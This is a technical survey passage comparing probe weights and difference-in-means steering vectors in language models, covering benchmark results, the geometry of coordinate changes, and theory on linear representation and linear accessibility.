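In language models, filters and patterns can also point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the probe weights and their patterns was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights also varied with the questions used for training, while the patterns were stable. The patterns and the difference in means, δ, had a median cosine of 0.99, but this agreement mostly follows from the algebra and is therefore weak evidence for δ. For a linear discriminant or a least-squares fit, the pattern is exactly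 proportional to δ regardless of how the model uses the concept, and for a good logistic probe it is nearly proportional.

### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, brought these ideas to the search for a truth direction in language models. They worked with simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and proposed the mass-mean probe, which starts from the difference between the average activation on true statements and the average on false ones. After centring the data, it estimates the probability that a statement is true as

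σ(δ·h), where σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities in logistic regression.

When the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, they use

σ((Σ⁻¹δ)·h)

instead, with Σ the within-class covariance. The corrected version has the same direction as the linear discriminant. A mass-mean probe thus keeps δ as the candidate for the truth direction and uses the covariance only to draw a better boundary.

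"The Geometry of Truth" motivates using the difference in means with a toy case. A model represents truth along a direction θₜ, so true statements differ from false ones by a shift along θₜ. It also represents an unrelated feature along a direction θ_f that is not orthogonal to θₜ, and this feature varies independently of whether a statement is true. A probe along θₜ would also pick up the unrelated feature, so logistic regression tilts the probe away from θ_f and doesn't return θₜ. The difference in means is θₜ, because the unrelated feature averages out.

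The best possible probe can differ from the direction the model uses for the concept, even with perfect data and no misleading correlations. The same is true in the French–Spanish example. Most of the within-class variation lies along (1, 1), which corresponds to θ_f, and the discriminant is 84 degrees from that direction. Adding the discriminant to an activation would change formality as well as language.

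The reason to drop the correction on new data is that it relies on the noise staying the same. Suppose that in another dataset formality no longer affects the first coordinate, so Σ is the identity. The old discriminant's accuracy falls to 99.0%, while δ's stays at 99.87%. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the discriminant's accuracy falls to 96.0% and δ's is still 99.87%. In experiments with LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes generalised to other kinds of statement about as well as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B models, but less well in the 7B model.

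The toy case depends on the other feature being independent of truth. If the Spanish texts in the French–Spanish example were also 2 units more formal on average, δ would be (6, 2), and adding it would make a text more formal as well as more Spanish. Converting the discriminant into a pattern would give the same direction, so neither estimator would separate language from formality.

Something like this occurs in LLaMA-2-13B, where Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite direction. They propose that some feature correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. Training on both sets at least partly cancels this feature's effects.

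*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger case of contamination. Its mean differences for six concepts nearly all pointed the same way. A single component accounted for 96.1% of the variation among them in Qwen3-235B and 68.0% in Llama-4-Scout, apparently because each contrast involved modifying the prompt. The average cosine between trained probes for the six concepts was only about 0.05. This may show that the probes found structure specific to each concept, as the paper argues, but the low cosines are weak evidence by themselves because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

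### When the estimators agree

The discriminant and the difference in means point the same way exactly when Σδ is a multiple of δ, which means that δ lies along one of the principal axes of the spread within the classes. Braun gives the simplest case, in which both classes spread equally in all directions. Equal spread is necessary only if the two must coincide for every possible δ, so *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) overstates the condition when it says they coincide only in that case. If formality in the example had a variance of 25 and no correlation with the first coordinate, the spread would be very uneven, but both estimators would still return (1, 0).

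A researcher can measure how much of a disagreement comes from correlations by shuffling each coordinate separately within each class. This removes the correlations between coordinates but leaves the class means unchanged. In the French–Spanish example, the discriminant computed from the shuffled data is δ. In real data, the coordinates have unequal variances, so even after shuffling, the discriminant would divide each entry of δ by that coordinate's variance and could point in a different direction from δ.

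When the two directions differ, the angle between them is always less than 90 degrees, because δ·Σ⁻¹δ is positive. It can come very close to 90 degrees, though. If the largest within-class variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine is at least

2√κ / (1 + κ).

In the example, κ is 9, so the cosine must be at least 0.6, and it is 0.78. When κ is 10,000, the cosine is only guaranteed to be at least 0.02. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies one direction through the other, using conditions under which the two are strongly correlated. Sadeghi and Becker measured low cosines, so such conditions don't hold everywhere.

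The conditions under which standard methods agree do seem to hold in some cases. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference in means for compassion and honesty. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the lower figure to greater overlap between the classes, which makes logistic regression rotate its boundary to classify more examples correctly.

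Overlap can't be the whole explanation. Halving the distance between the means in the French–Spanish example makes the classes overlap much more, but the discriminant stays 39 degrees from δ, because shortening δ changes neither direction. Either the shape of the within-class spread or the training procedure must also matter. A penalty strong enough to keep logistic regression close to δ on well-separated classes may let it move further away on harder ones. If so, some of the close agreement for compassion may come from the penalty rather than the model's activations.

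## How much does the choice of estimator change steering?

The difference in means steers a model better than probe weights more often than not, but the size of the advantage varies widely. In CLaS-Bench, it was 7 points for French and 79 for Greek. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, the difference in means scored more than twice as high as an equally accurate probe. On another benchmark, with 512 concepts, the probe weights were slightly ahead in four conditions and slightly behind in two. Taking the activations from a different token had a much larger effect there than switching estimators. In many of these comparisons, one vector also moved the activation further than the other, so part of the difference in steering may come from how far the activation moved rather than in which direction.

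### Early experiments on truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They steered the outputs of attention heads, the parallel components of each attention block, instead of the activation h. They trained a probe on every head, kept the heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones, and added a vector at those heads while the model generated its answer.

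"Inference-Time Intervention" compares three kinds of steering vector: the probe's weights, the difference in means, and a direction from contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. The difference in means worked best, even though the paper chose which attention heads to steer by probe accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a truth direction carries over to a new subject. They trained probes on one kind of statement, such as claims about which country a city is in, and steered LLaMA-2-13B on claims about what Spanish words mean in English. The prompt listed several statements labelled true or false and ended with an unlabelled one. They shifted the activations at the end of that statement and measured how much probability moved between the two labels. Logistic and mass-mean probes classified the Spanish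 statements about equally well, but steering with the mass-mean direction, which is δ, had a larger effect in most conditions, often by a wide margin.

The lengths of the vectors complicate this result. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave that statement the probe's average score for true ones. For δ, this means moving all the way from one class mean to the other. For probe weights w at an angle θ to δ, the scaled vector has length

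‖δ‖ cos θ,

and its component along δ covers only cos²θ of the distance between the means. That is where the 61% in the French–Spanish example came from. The cosines that Sadeghi and Becker measured between δ and good probes, 0.25 to 0.46, would give only 6% to 21%. A weak effect could therefore mean that the probe points the wrong way, or just that the push was too small.

### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

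*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored the same vectors separately on detecting a concept and on steering the model with it. The tests covered 500 concepts per layer, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The detection test also included hard negatives, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

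The steering test added each vector to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
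|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Detection is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, and both columns average over the four layers. The first three methods differed only slightly in detection, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the difference-in-means method steered 2.4 times as well as the probe. It beat the probe at all four layers, steering about three times as well at the earlier layer of each model and at most twice as well at the later one. The probe's steering score hardly changed with the layer.

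The difference in means did better than the other method, but all of these scores are poor compared with prompting, which tells the model to include the concept.

The first principal component detected concepts badly but steered slightly better than the probe. Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a very long list. Each vector has a label describing what it seems to represent. Choosing the vector that best separated the training examples, instead of the one whose label matched the concept, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

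ReFT-r1 also uses a single vector, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make text containing the concept more probable when added to the model's activations. It detected concepts about as well as the difference in means, δ, and steered more than twice as well, so δ was far from the best available steering direction for these concepts.

A vector trained only to steer, by raising the probability of text containing the concept, scored 0.026, the lowest of all. Wu and colleagues fixed the length of every other vector but left this one's free, because fixing it made the vector hard to use for steering. The steering strengths they tried may therefore have suited it badly.

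For the other vectors, they fixed the length at 1 and tried 14 strengths per concept, choosing the best on five instructions and testing it on five more. This is a better control than using one strength for everything, but the range still depended on the vector, because they multiplied each of the 14 factors by the largest score the vector gave to any activation in the detection data. Probes tend to put little weight on directions in which activations vary widely, so their largest scores tend to be smaller. In the French–Spanish example, with 500 texts in each language, the largest score would be about 6.0 along δ and 3.8 along the discriminant, so the strongest push along the discriminant would be more than a third smaller. If the probe often did best with the largest of the 14 factors, a wider range would narrow the gap.

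The nearly equal detection scores may also be less impressive than they look. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the two sets differed in author as well as in concept. A classifier that used only word counts, not Gemma's activations, scored 0.914. When the label is that easy to predict, many directions can reach 0.94, and we have little reason to expect them all to steer equally well.

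### Smaller gaps and reversals

A smaller comparison found much less difference between estimators. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) steered layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B on six kinds of behaviour, with 50 prompts for each. Their success rate is the increase in the percentage of answers showing the desired behaviour, so one extra answer adds 2 percentage points.

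| Behaviour | Difference in means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38% | 24% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 16% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 10% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 2% | 8% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 14% | 14% |

The difference in means averages 19.7% and the probe 17.3%, but the whole gap comes from the first behaviour. Without it, both average exactly 16%.

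Zhao and colleagues thought that irrelevant features in the activations were making both vectors worse. They passed each activation through a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features and kept the k features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They set the rest to zero, rebuilt the activations, and recomputed both vectors from them. They tried four values of k, from 1,000 to 10,000. With the best of the four, they report improvements over the original vector on four of the six behaviours for the probe and five for the difference in means.

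Choosing the best of four values of k on only 50 prompts makes denoising look better than it is, though. With the same k for all six behaviours, the denoised probe averages between 12.3% and 16.3%, below the original probe for every k. The denoised difference in means averages between 19.0% and 23.3%, and beats the original difference in means for three of the four values of k. If noise in the activations were the main problem with probe weights, denoising should have helped the probe most.

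The largest set of counter-examples is in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026). The paper compares five estimators on Llama-3.1-8B with 512 concepts: fears, moods, places someone might love, kinds of expert and personas. Each concept had 400 prompts asking for an opinion on a general statement. Half began with an instruction that invoked the concept, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

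Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which the chat format uses to introduce the model's reply: a marker that opens a label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. Davarmanesh and colleagues computed separate vectors from the activations at each of these positions. They also tried using, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attended most to the instruction. The table gives average steering scores.

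| Source of the activations | Difference in means | Logistic regression | Linear regression | Principal component | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 49.4% | 55.1% | 34.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 24.3% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 42.1% | 44.6% | 40.2% | 40.9% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 40.0% | 41.5% | 34.6% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 74.4% | 69.7% | 50.8% | 73.8% | 78.2% |

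A recursive feature machine (RFM) fits a nonlinear classifier and returns the direction to which the classifier's output is most sensitive on average.

Logistic regression scored 1.5 to 5.7 points higher than the difference in means at all four fixed positions. It scored 4.7 points lower when attention determined the position, and 2.8 points lower under a variant that averaged attention over the prompts. The position had a much larger effect than the estimator. Changing the position raised the score for the difference in means from 24.3% to 74.4%.

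Which estimator steers better also depends on the concept, which the averages don't show. At the opening marker, logistic regression scored 38.0% on experts and the difference in means only 9.2%, but on fears the difference in means scored 72.5% and logistic regression 59.8%. For moods at the closing marker, all five estimators scored between 95.7% and 99.0%, so the choice made almost no difference. Testing only one of these sets could therefore give a misleading picture of how the estimators compare.

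The principal component stays within 2 points of the difference in means throughout, whereas the one in the Gemma benchmark could barely detect concepts. The two methods have the same name but compute different directions. Davarmanesh and colleagues took differences between positive and negative prompts and did not subtract their average, so δ dominated the result. Wu and colleagues centred the positive examples and found the direction in which they varied most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes the extreme case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector, so a principal component of the variation is undefined.

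Logistic and linear regression are both linear probes and were trained on the same labels here, yet their steering scores differed by 19 points when the position was chosen using attention. Classification accuracy may not reveal such a gap. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) used the same three supervised estimators to detect hallucinated answers from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. At the best single layer, logistic regression was 92.8% accurate, linear regression 92.0% and the recursive feature machine 91.6%. The order reversed when the directions learned from question answering were applied to a more general hallucination test, where logistic regression scored 71.0%, linear regression 78.6% and the recursive feature machine 82.0%. Linear regression therefore transferred better than logistic regression, although it steered worse on most of the 512 concepts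 in the steering study. The two studies used different concepts, so this is only indirect evidence.

Changing the labels helped more than changing the estimator. An instruction to act like someone afraid of snakes matters more when the question is about fear than when it is about the colour of the sky, but both prompts ordinarily get the label 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced that 1 with the chosen token's attention to the instruction. Linear regression, the weakest estimator when they used attention to choose the token position, rose from 50.8% to 83.5%, above every method in the bottom row of the table. The recursive feature machine rose from 78.2% to 94.8%. They allowed stronger steering with the new labels, but when they tried the stronger settings on the recursive feature machine with the old labels, its average stayed at 78%.

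Length is easier to interpret in this study because all the vectors had length 1 and the strengths came from the same range. But a probe vector at an angle θ to δ moves the activation only cos θ times as far along δ as δ itself does. If only movement along δ mattered, equal lengths would put probe weights at a disadvantage, yet logistic regression performed best at the four fixed positions.

The scoring may explain some of the disagreement with the Gemma benchmark. Davarmanesh and colleagues asked the model five questions per concept, had GPT-4o judge whether the concept showed, and took the highest score over all strengths for each question. A vector could therefore succeed even if it worked at only one strength. In the Gemma benchmark, the model also lost points for ignoring the instruction or writing badly. That benchmark would penalise probe weights more if they also change unrelated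 things, as the discriminant changes formality in the French–Spanish example. This explanation is only a guess, because none of these studies scored the same vectors both ways.

### Prompt format and agreement between examples

Even with the estimator fixed, two very different vectors can steer about equally well. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used only the difference in means, at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat, and varied the format of the training prompts. They used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and opinions, and seven formats that differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or gave five worked examples. For each dataset and format, they trained a vector on 250 examples and tested it on 500 questions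 in a standard format.

The vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost orthogonal. Repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples in the same format gave vectors with cosines above 0.99, so chance variation in the training examples can't explain the differences between formats. Yet the vectors from every format moved the answers in the desired direction on average, and no format was clearly best.

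Vectors with similar average effects can still change the answers to different questions. In his longer study of the same experiments, Braun found that for many pairs of formats, the vectors' average effects had a correlation above 0.8 across datasets. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative.

For about a third of all questions, steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Each training example gives a difference vector, the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer, and δ is the average of these vectors. Braun and colleagues found that steering had a larger effect and backfired less often in datasets where the difference vectors pointed in similar directions to δ.

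The lengths show how weak the agreement usually was. If the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and δ is shorter than a typical one of them. Suppose they all have the same length L. Their average cosine similarity with δ is then

‖δ‖ / L.

Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as δ in the datasets easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. These ratios correspond to average cosines with δ of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even for the easiest behaviours, δ was a fairly rough summary of what changed in each example.

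Length again explains part of the link between agreement and steering. Braun and colleagues added δ at its natural length, so poor agreement also meant a smaller push, which would have a smaller effect even in the right direction. But agreement also predicted how often steering went the wrong way. This is better evidence that direction matters, because shortening a vector weakens its effect but usually doesn't reverse it.

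Prompt formats with an instruction but no prefilled answer also didn't steer better than the others, even though they produced very consistent differences. For most datasets, ten examples were enough to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 to the one from the full data. One likely reason this consistency didn't improve steering is that all the positive examples contain the same instruction, so the differences share whatever it adds to the activation, relevant or not.

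The other predictor was how well the two classes separated along δ. In the datasets that were hard to steer, the positive and negative activations overlapped considerably along it. Braun then fitted a linear discriminant and a logistic probe to the same activations and found directions with little or no overlap, even for these datasets. But he measured the separation on the 1,000 activations used for fitting. With so few points in 4,096 dimensions, even perfect separation is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly in a direction that δ misses. He also didn't steer with the discriminant or the probe weights, so we don't know whether either would have worked better on the behaviours that δ failed to change.

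## Are a probe and a steering vector the same kind of object?

A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object. A steering vector is a displacement that moves an activation from one point to another, while a probe is a function that takes an activation and returns a number. In a model with d = 4,096, both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers, so a researcher can add a probe's weights to an activation, or compute the cosine between the two lists, without getting an error. But the result of either operation depends on the coordinates used for the activations.

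### How each one changes with the coordinates

Suppose a hillside rises 100 metres for every kilometre east and 50 metres for every kilometre north. The slope (100, 50) works like a probe, because it gives the height gained on any walk. A walk of 2 kilometres east and 1 kilometre north is a displacement, (2, 1), and it gains 250 metres. If we measure eastward distance in metres but keep northward distance in kilometres, the walk becomes (2000, 1) and the slope becomes (0.1, 50). The height gained is still 250 metres, but the Euclidean cosine between the slope and the walk falls from 1 to 0.0025.

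The same thing happens with activations. If the coordinates change from h to Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, then

v becomes Av, and w becomes A⁻ᵀw,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The probe's score stays the same, because

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h.

The product w·v, the amount by which adding v raises the score, also stays the same under a change of coordinates A. But the cosine divides w·v by the lengths of Av and A⁻ᵀw, which can change. If w·v is positive, some choice of A makes Av and A⁻ᵀw parallel, and others bring the angle between them as close to 90 degrees as one likes. Only the sign of the cosine is the same for every A, so the low cosines that Sadeghi and Becker measured between good probes and δ depend on the coordinates used.

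Rotations and reflections are an exception. For them A⁻ᵀ equals A, so probes and steering vectors change in the same way and all cosines stay the same. The two kinds of object behave differently only when a change of coordinates stretches some directions more than others.

### Getting a displacement from a probe

A slope alone doesn't determine which way to walk. Half of all directions lead uphill, and half of all steering vectors raise a given probe's score. One way to choose is to take the shortest displacement that raises the score by a set amount ρ, but "shortest" requires an inner product. With the inner product uᵀMv, the answer is a formula that *FishBack* (2026) uses for steering:

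v = ρM⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w).

If M is the identity, v points along w. Anyone who steers with probe weights has therefore chosen Euclidean length, perhaps without meaning to. Park and colleagues say in their work on softmax that adding a probe vector to an activation is valid only when the geometry is Euclidean. That claim is a little too strong, because adding w raises the score in any coordinates, although the other changes it causes are arbitrary.

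The formula also explains the conversion from filters to patterns that Haufe and colleagues introduced. If M is Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance of the activations, the displacement points along Σw, which is their pattern. Neuroscientists still use this conversion, for example to interpret classifiers of brain scans in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*. Under a change of coordinates Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so Σw becomes

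AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀw = AΣw,

which is how a displacement should change. The linear discriminant and δ, which this conversion links, are therefore not rival directions: one is a function and the other is the displacement that matches it.

Yao and colleagues prove that the weights w alone are not enough to turn a probe into a displacement. In two or more dimensions, the only rule that uses just w and is consistent under every invertible A is the one that always returns zero.

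The further M is from the right inner product, the larger the displacement can be compared with what is necessary. "FishBack" measures the size of a displacement by its squared length under the right inner product. If the two inner products assign squared lengths whose ratio varies between 1 and 4 across directions, using the wrong one makes the displacement's squared length at most 56% larger than necessary. If the ratio varies between 1 and 100, the squared length can be about 25 times as large as necessary.

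### A family of claims

Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that researchers who seem to be testing the same hypothesis may be testing different members of it. They ask researchers to specify four things:

1. Which changes of coordinates count as redescribing the same representation.
2. What kind of object stands for the concept, such as a displacement, a function or a subspace, and how it transforms.
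3. What procedure produces the object.
4. What property the researcher claims the object has.

Suppose we replace each activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. Running the procedure on the transformed activations must give the transformed object, and the claimed property must hold in both sets of coordinates or in neither. Difference in means passes the first test for every invertible A, because the average of the vectors Ah is A times the average of the vectors h. The unregularised discriminant also passes this test for every invertible A. A probe with a penalty on its squared weights passes only when A is a rotation or reflection, because the penalty depends on Euclidean length, which other transformations don't preserve.

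Yao and colleagues audit common quantities in this way. These entries bear on concept directions:

| Quantity | Changes of coordinates it survives | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Span of a set of vectors | Any invertible linear map | No inner product |
| Leading principal components | Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | An inner product, up to scale |
| Cosine, angle or orthogonality | Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | An inner product, up to scale |
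| Size of an intervention | Rotations and reflections | An inner product with a fixed scale |

The audit has no separate row for the difference in means, but Yao and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that it needs no inner product. A researcher can therefore compute δ for French–Spanish and δ for grammatical gender without choosing an inner product, but needs one to claim that the two are orthogonal or to compare the effects of two steering vectors "of equal length".

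Yao and colleagues discuss the work of Arditi and colleagues on how language models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues computed a single difference in means and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they scaled it to length 1 and projected it out. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues took both as evidence of a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each intervention but think the combined conclusion is stronger than either supports. Projection also uses the same vector twice. In h − (u·h)u, the u inside the brackets reads the activation and the u outside changes it. If these two roles call for different vectors, a probe w and a steering vector v, one can use h − (w·h)v/(w·v) instead, which sets the probe's score to zero in any coordinates.

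### Does a trained model have one true set of coordinates?

If two sets of weights compute the same function but give different cosines, the cosine is not a property of the function. One could object that the model's coordinates are not arbitrary, because training produces one particular set of weights. Yao and colleagues agree that a cosine measured in those coordinates is a fact about those weights. They say that anyone who wants to claim more should show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do.

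The strength of this reply depends on which coordinate changes can be made without altering a model's predictions. In simple networks, many can. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied a hidden layer of small image classifiers by an invertible matrix and adjusted the next weights to compensate, which left the predictions identical. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a classifier of photographs, about 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour when the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others.

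A transformer is less flexible because many language models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root mean square and so depends on its Euclidean length. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that one can rotate the activations before this step and rotate them back afterwards without changing the output. This works for general rotations only after folding the learned scaling factor for each coordinate into the neighbouring weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the factors stay where they are and differ between coordinates, the only rotations and reflections that still work are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. Random reorderings and sign flips changed the output scores of Llama-3.1-8B by less than 0.0001.

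None of these changes affects Euclidean cosines. For activations taken between layers, where most steering happens, the architecture therefore gives much less reason to distrust these cosines than Cain's experiments suggest. But it doesn't favor them over cosines under Σ⁻¹, which are also unaffected. Even with the coordinates completely fixed, someone who steers with w still needs a reason to think that Euclidean length measures the side effects they want to avoid.

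Inside attention there is more freedom. Each head compares a query vector q with key vectors k through the product q·k. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all the keys by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves every product unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two keys. Yao and colleagues point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarities. Two models that compute the same function could end up discarding different tokens. Many models also rotate queries and keys to encode position, which leaves fewer possible changes, but still enough to alter cosines. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two keys by

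(k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the model's queries. This is the average squared change in the product q·k when one key replaces the other, and it is the same in all the allowed coordinates. At the final layer, any invertible change is possible again, and the causal inner product is one response to that.

Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep their coordinates in place. But for separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no reordering and sign-flipping of one model's coordinates matched the full set to the other's on held-out activations. The angles between concepts could still be similar in those models, because a rotation would change the coordinates without changing any angle.

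### Representing a feature and reading it

The distinction also matters when nobody changes the coordinates. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i in the text and aᵢ is its representation vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is within a small error ε of zᵢ. Adding aᵢ to an activation raises feature i by 1 and leaves the others alone, so aᵢ is the ideal steering vector.

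Accurate reading requires bᵢ·aᵢ to be close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ to be close to 0 for every other feature j. It doesn't require two features' representation vectors to be orthogonal, or a feature's probe and representation vector to be parallel. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". For example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1). The probes b_cat = (1, −1) and b_happy = (0, 1) then read both features perfectly, although each probe is 45 degrees from its own feature's representation vector. As in Marks and Tegmark's toy case, each probe is tilted so that the other feature doesn't affect its reading.

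Linear accessibility is also the more demanding claim. Suppose at most k of m features are present in any one text. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of coordinates proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover the features. Garg and colleagues show that linear probes need a number that grows almost in proportion to k². A model could therefore store features as directions but have too few coordinates for linear probes to read them all accurately.

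Their Proposition 9 shows how far apart the two kinds of vector can be. Take vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a* and b* of length 1 that are nearly orthogonal to one another, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + s·a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + s·b*, with s = √(1/τ − 1).

The number τ is the desired cosine between a feature's two vectors. If τ is 0.1, then s is 3. Treating the starting vectors as exactly orthogonal gives

- bᵢ·aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ = 0, so every probe reads its feature perfectly;
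- ‖aᵢ‖² = ‖bᵢ‖² = 1 + 9 = 10;
- cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) = 1/10, an angle of 84 degrees;
- cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) = cos(bᵢ, bⱼ) = 9/10, an angle of 26 degrees.

Someone comparing representation vectors by Euclidean cosine would think all the features were nearly the same. Steering with probe weights would be worse, because adding bᵢ raises feature i's score by 10 and every other feature's score by 9, while adding aᵢ raises feature i's score by 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

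This shows that such a geometry is possible, but not that trained models have it. The construction also needs more coordinates. In the proof, the number needed grows with (1 + s)⁴, which is 256 here, compared with 1 for the simple construction in which aᵢ and bᵢ are equal. The odd geometry also depends on the inner product. If the starting vectors are exactly orthogonal, there is a matrix M with Maᵢ = bᵢ for every feature, and the representation vectors are all orthogonal under the inner product defined by M.

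Proposition 11 limits the effect by restricting lengths. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, then

cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) ≥ (1 − ε)/γ².

In the example the vectors have length √10, and with no error the bound is exactly 0.1, so the construction is as extreme as those lengths allow. If γ is 1 and the error shrinks to zero, each feature's two vectors must coincide and different features must be orthogonal. Slightly larger values of γ and ε weaken these constraints considerably. With γ = 1.1 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed cosine between a feature's two vectors falls to 0.79, and the bound allows cosines of up to 0.68 between different features. Restricting the lengths also relies on an inner product again, because the lengths are Euclidean.

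Garg and colleagues apply the distinction to sparse autoencoders, which have one set of weights for reading a feature from an activation and another for rebuilding the activation. Researchers have disagreed about which set contains the "true" feature directions. On this account, a feature can have one direction for reading and another for rebuilding, and neither is truer than the other.

### What models with identical outputs must share

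Some linear properties don't depend on the choice of coordinates. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) consider two models that give every next token the same probability after every text. Suppose both have the same number of coordinates, and that in at least one of them the context embeddings and the differences between unembedding vectors each span the whole space. Then an invertible matrix converts one model's context embeddings into the other's, and its inverse transpose converts the unembedding differences. These are the same two laws as before, now relating two models. The conversion keeps parallel vectors parallel but may not keep orthogonal vectors orthogonal.

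Parallel word differences correspond to a pattern in the output probabilities. In the simplest case, the difference between the unembedding vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when

log [P(easy | x) / P(easiest | x)] = β log [P(lucky | x) / P(luckiest | x)]

for every text x, with the same nonzero constant β. No such pattern corresponds to a right angle between two differences. If the vectors don't span the whole space, the parts that never affect the output can differ arbitrarily between the models, and the result holds only for the parts that do affect it.

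The "all or none" theorem is about questions appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" Suppose that, in the part of the space that decides between "yes" and "no", the context embedding after the question is a fixed matrix times the embedding of the text alone, plus a fixed vector. A linear probe on the text's embedding then gives the model's relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". Marconato and colleagues prove that if one model has this property in the parts of the space that affect its output, every model with the same output probabilities has it too. A model's outputs can therefore determine that such a probe exists, but they don't determine the probe's Euclidean angle to a steering vector.

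The theorem covers only the final layer and requires exactly equal probabilities; near-equality isn't enough. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close in average Kullback–Leibler divergence, though no linear map relates their embeddings. They also trained image classifiers that performed similarly but had quite dissimilar representations. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the representations of large models may differ less than in the worst case.

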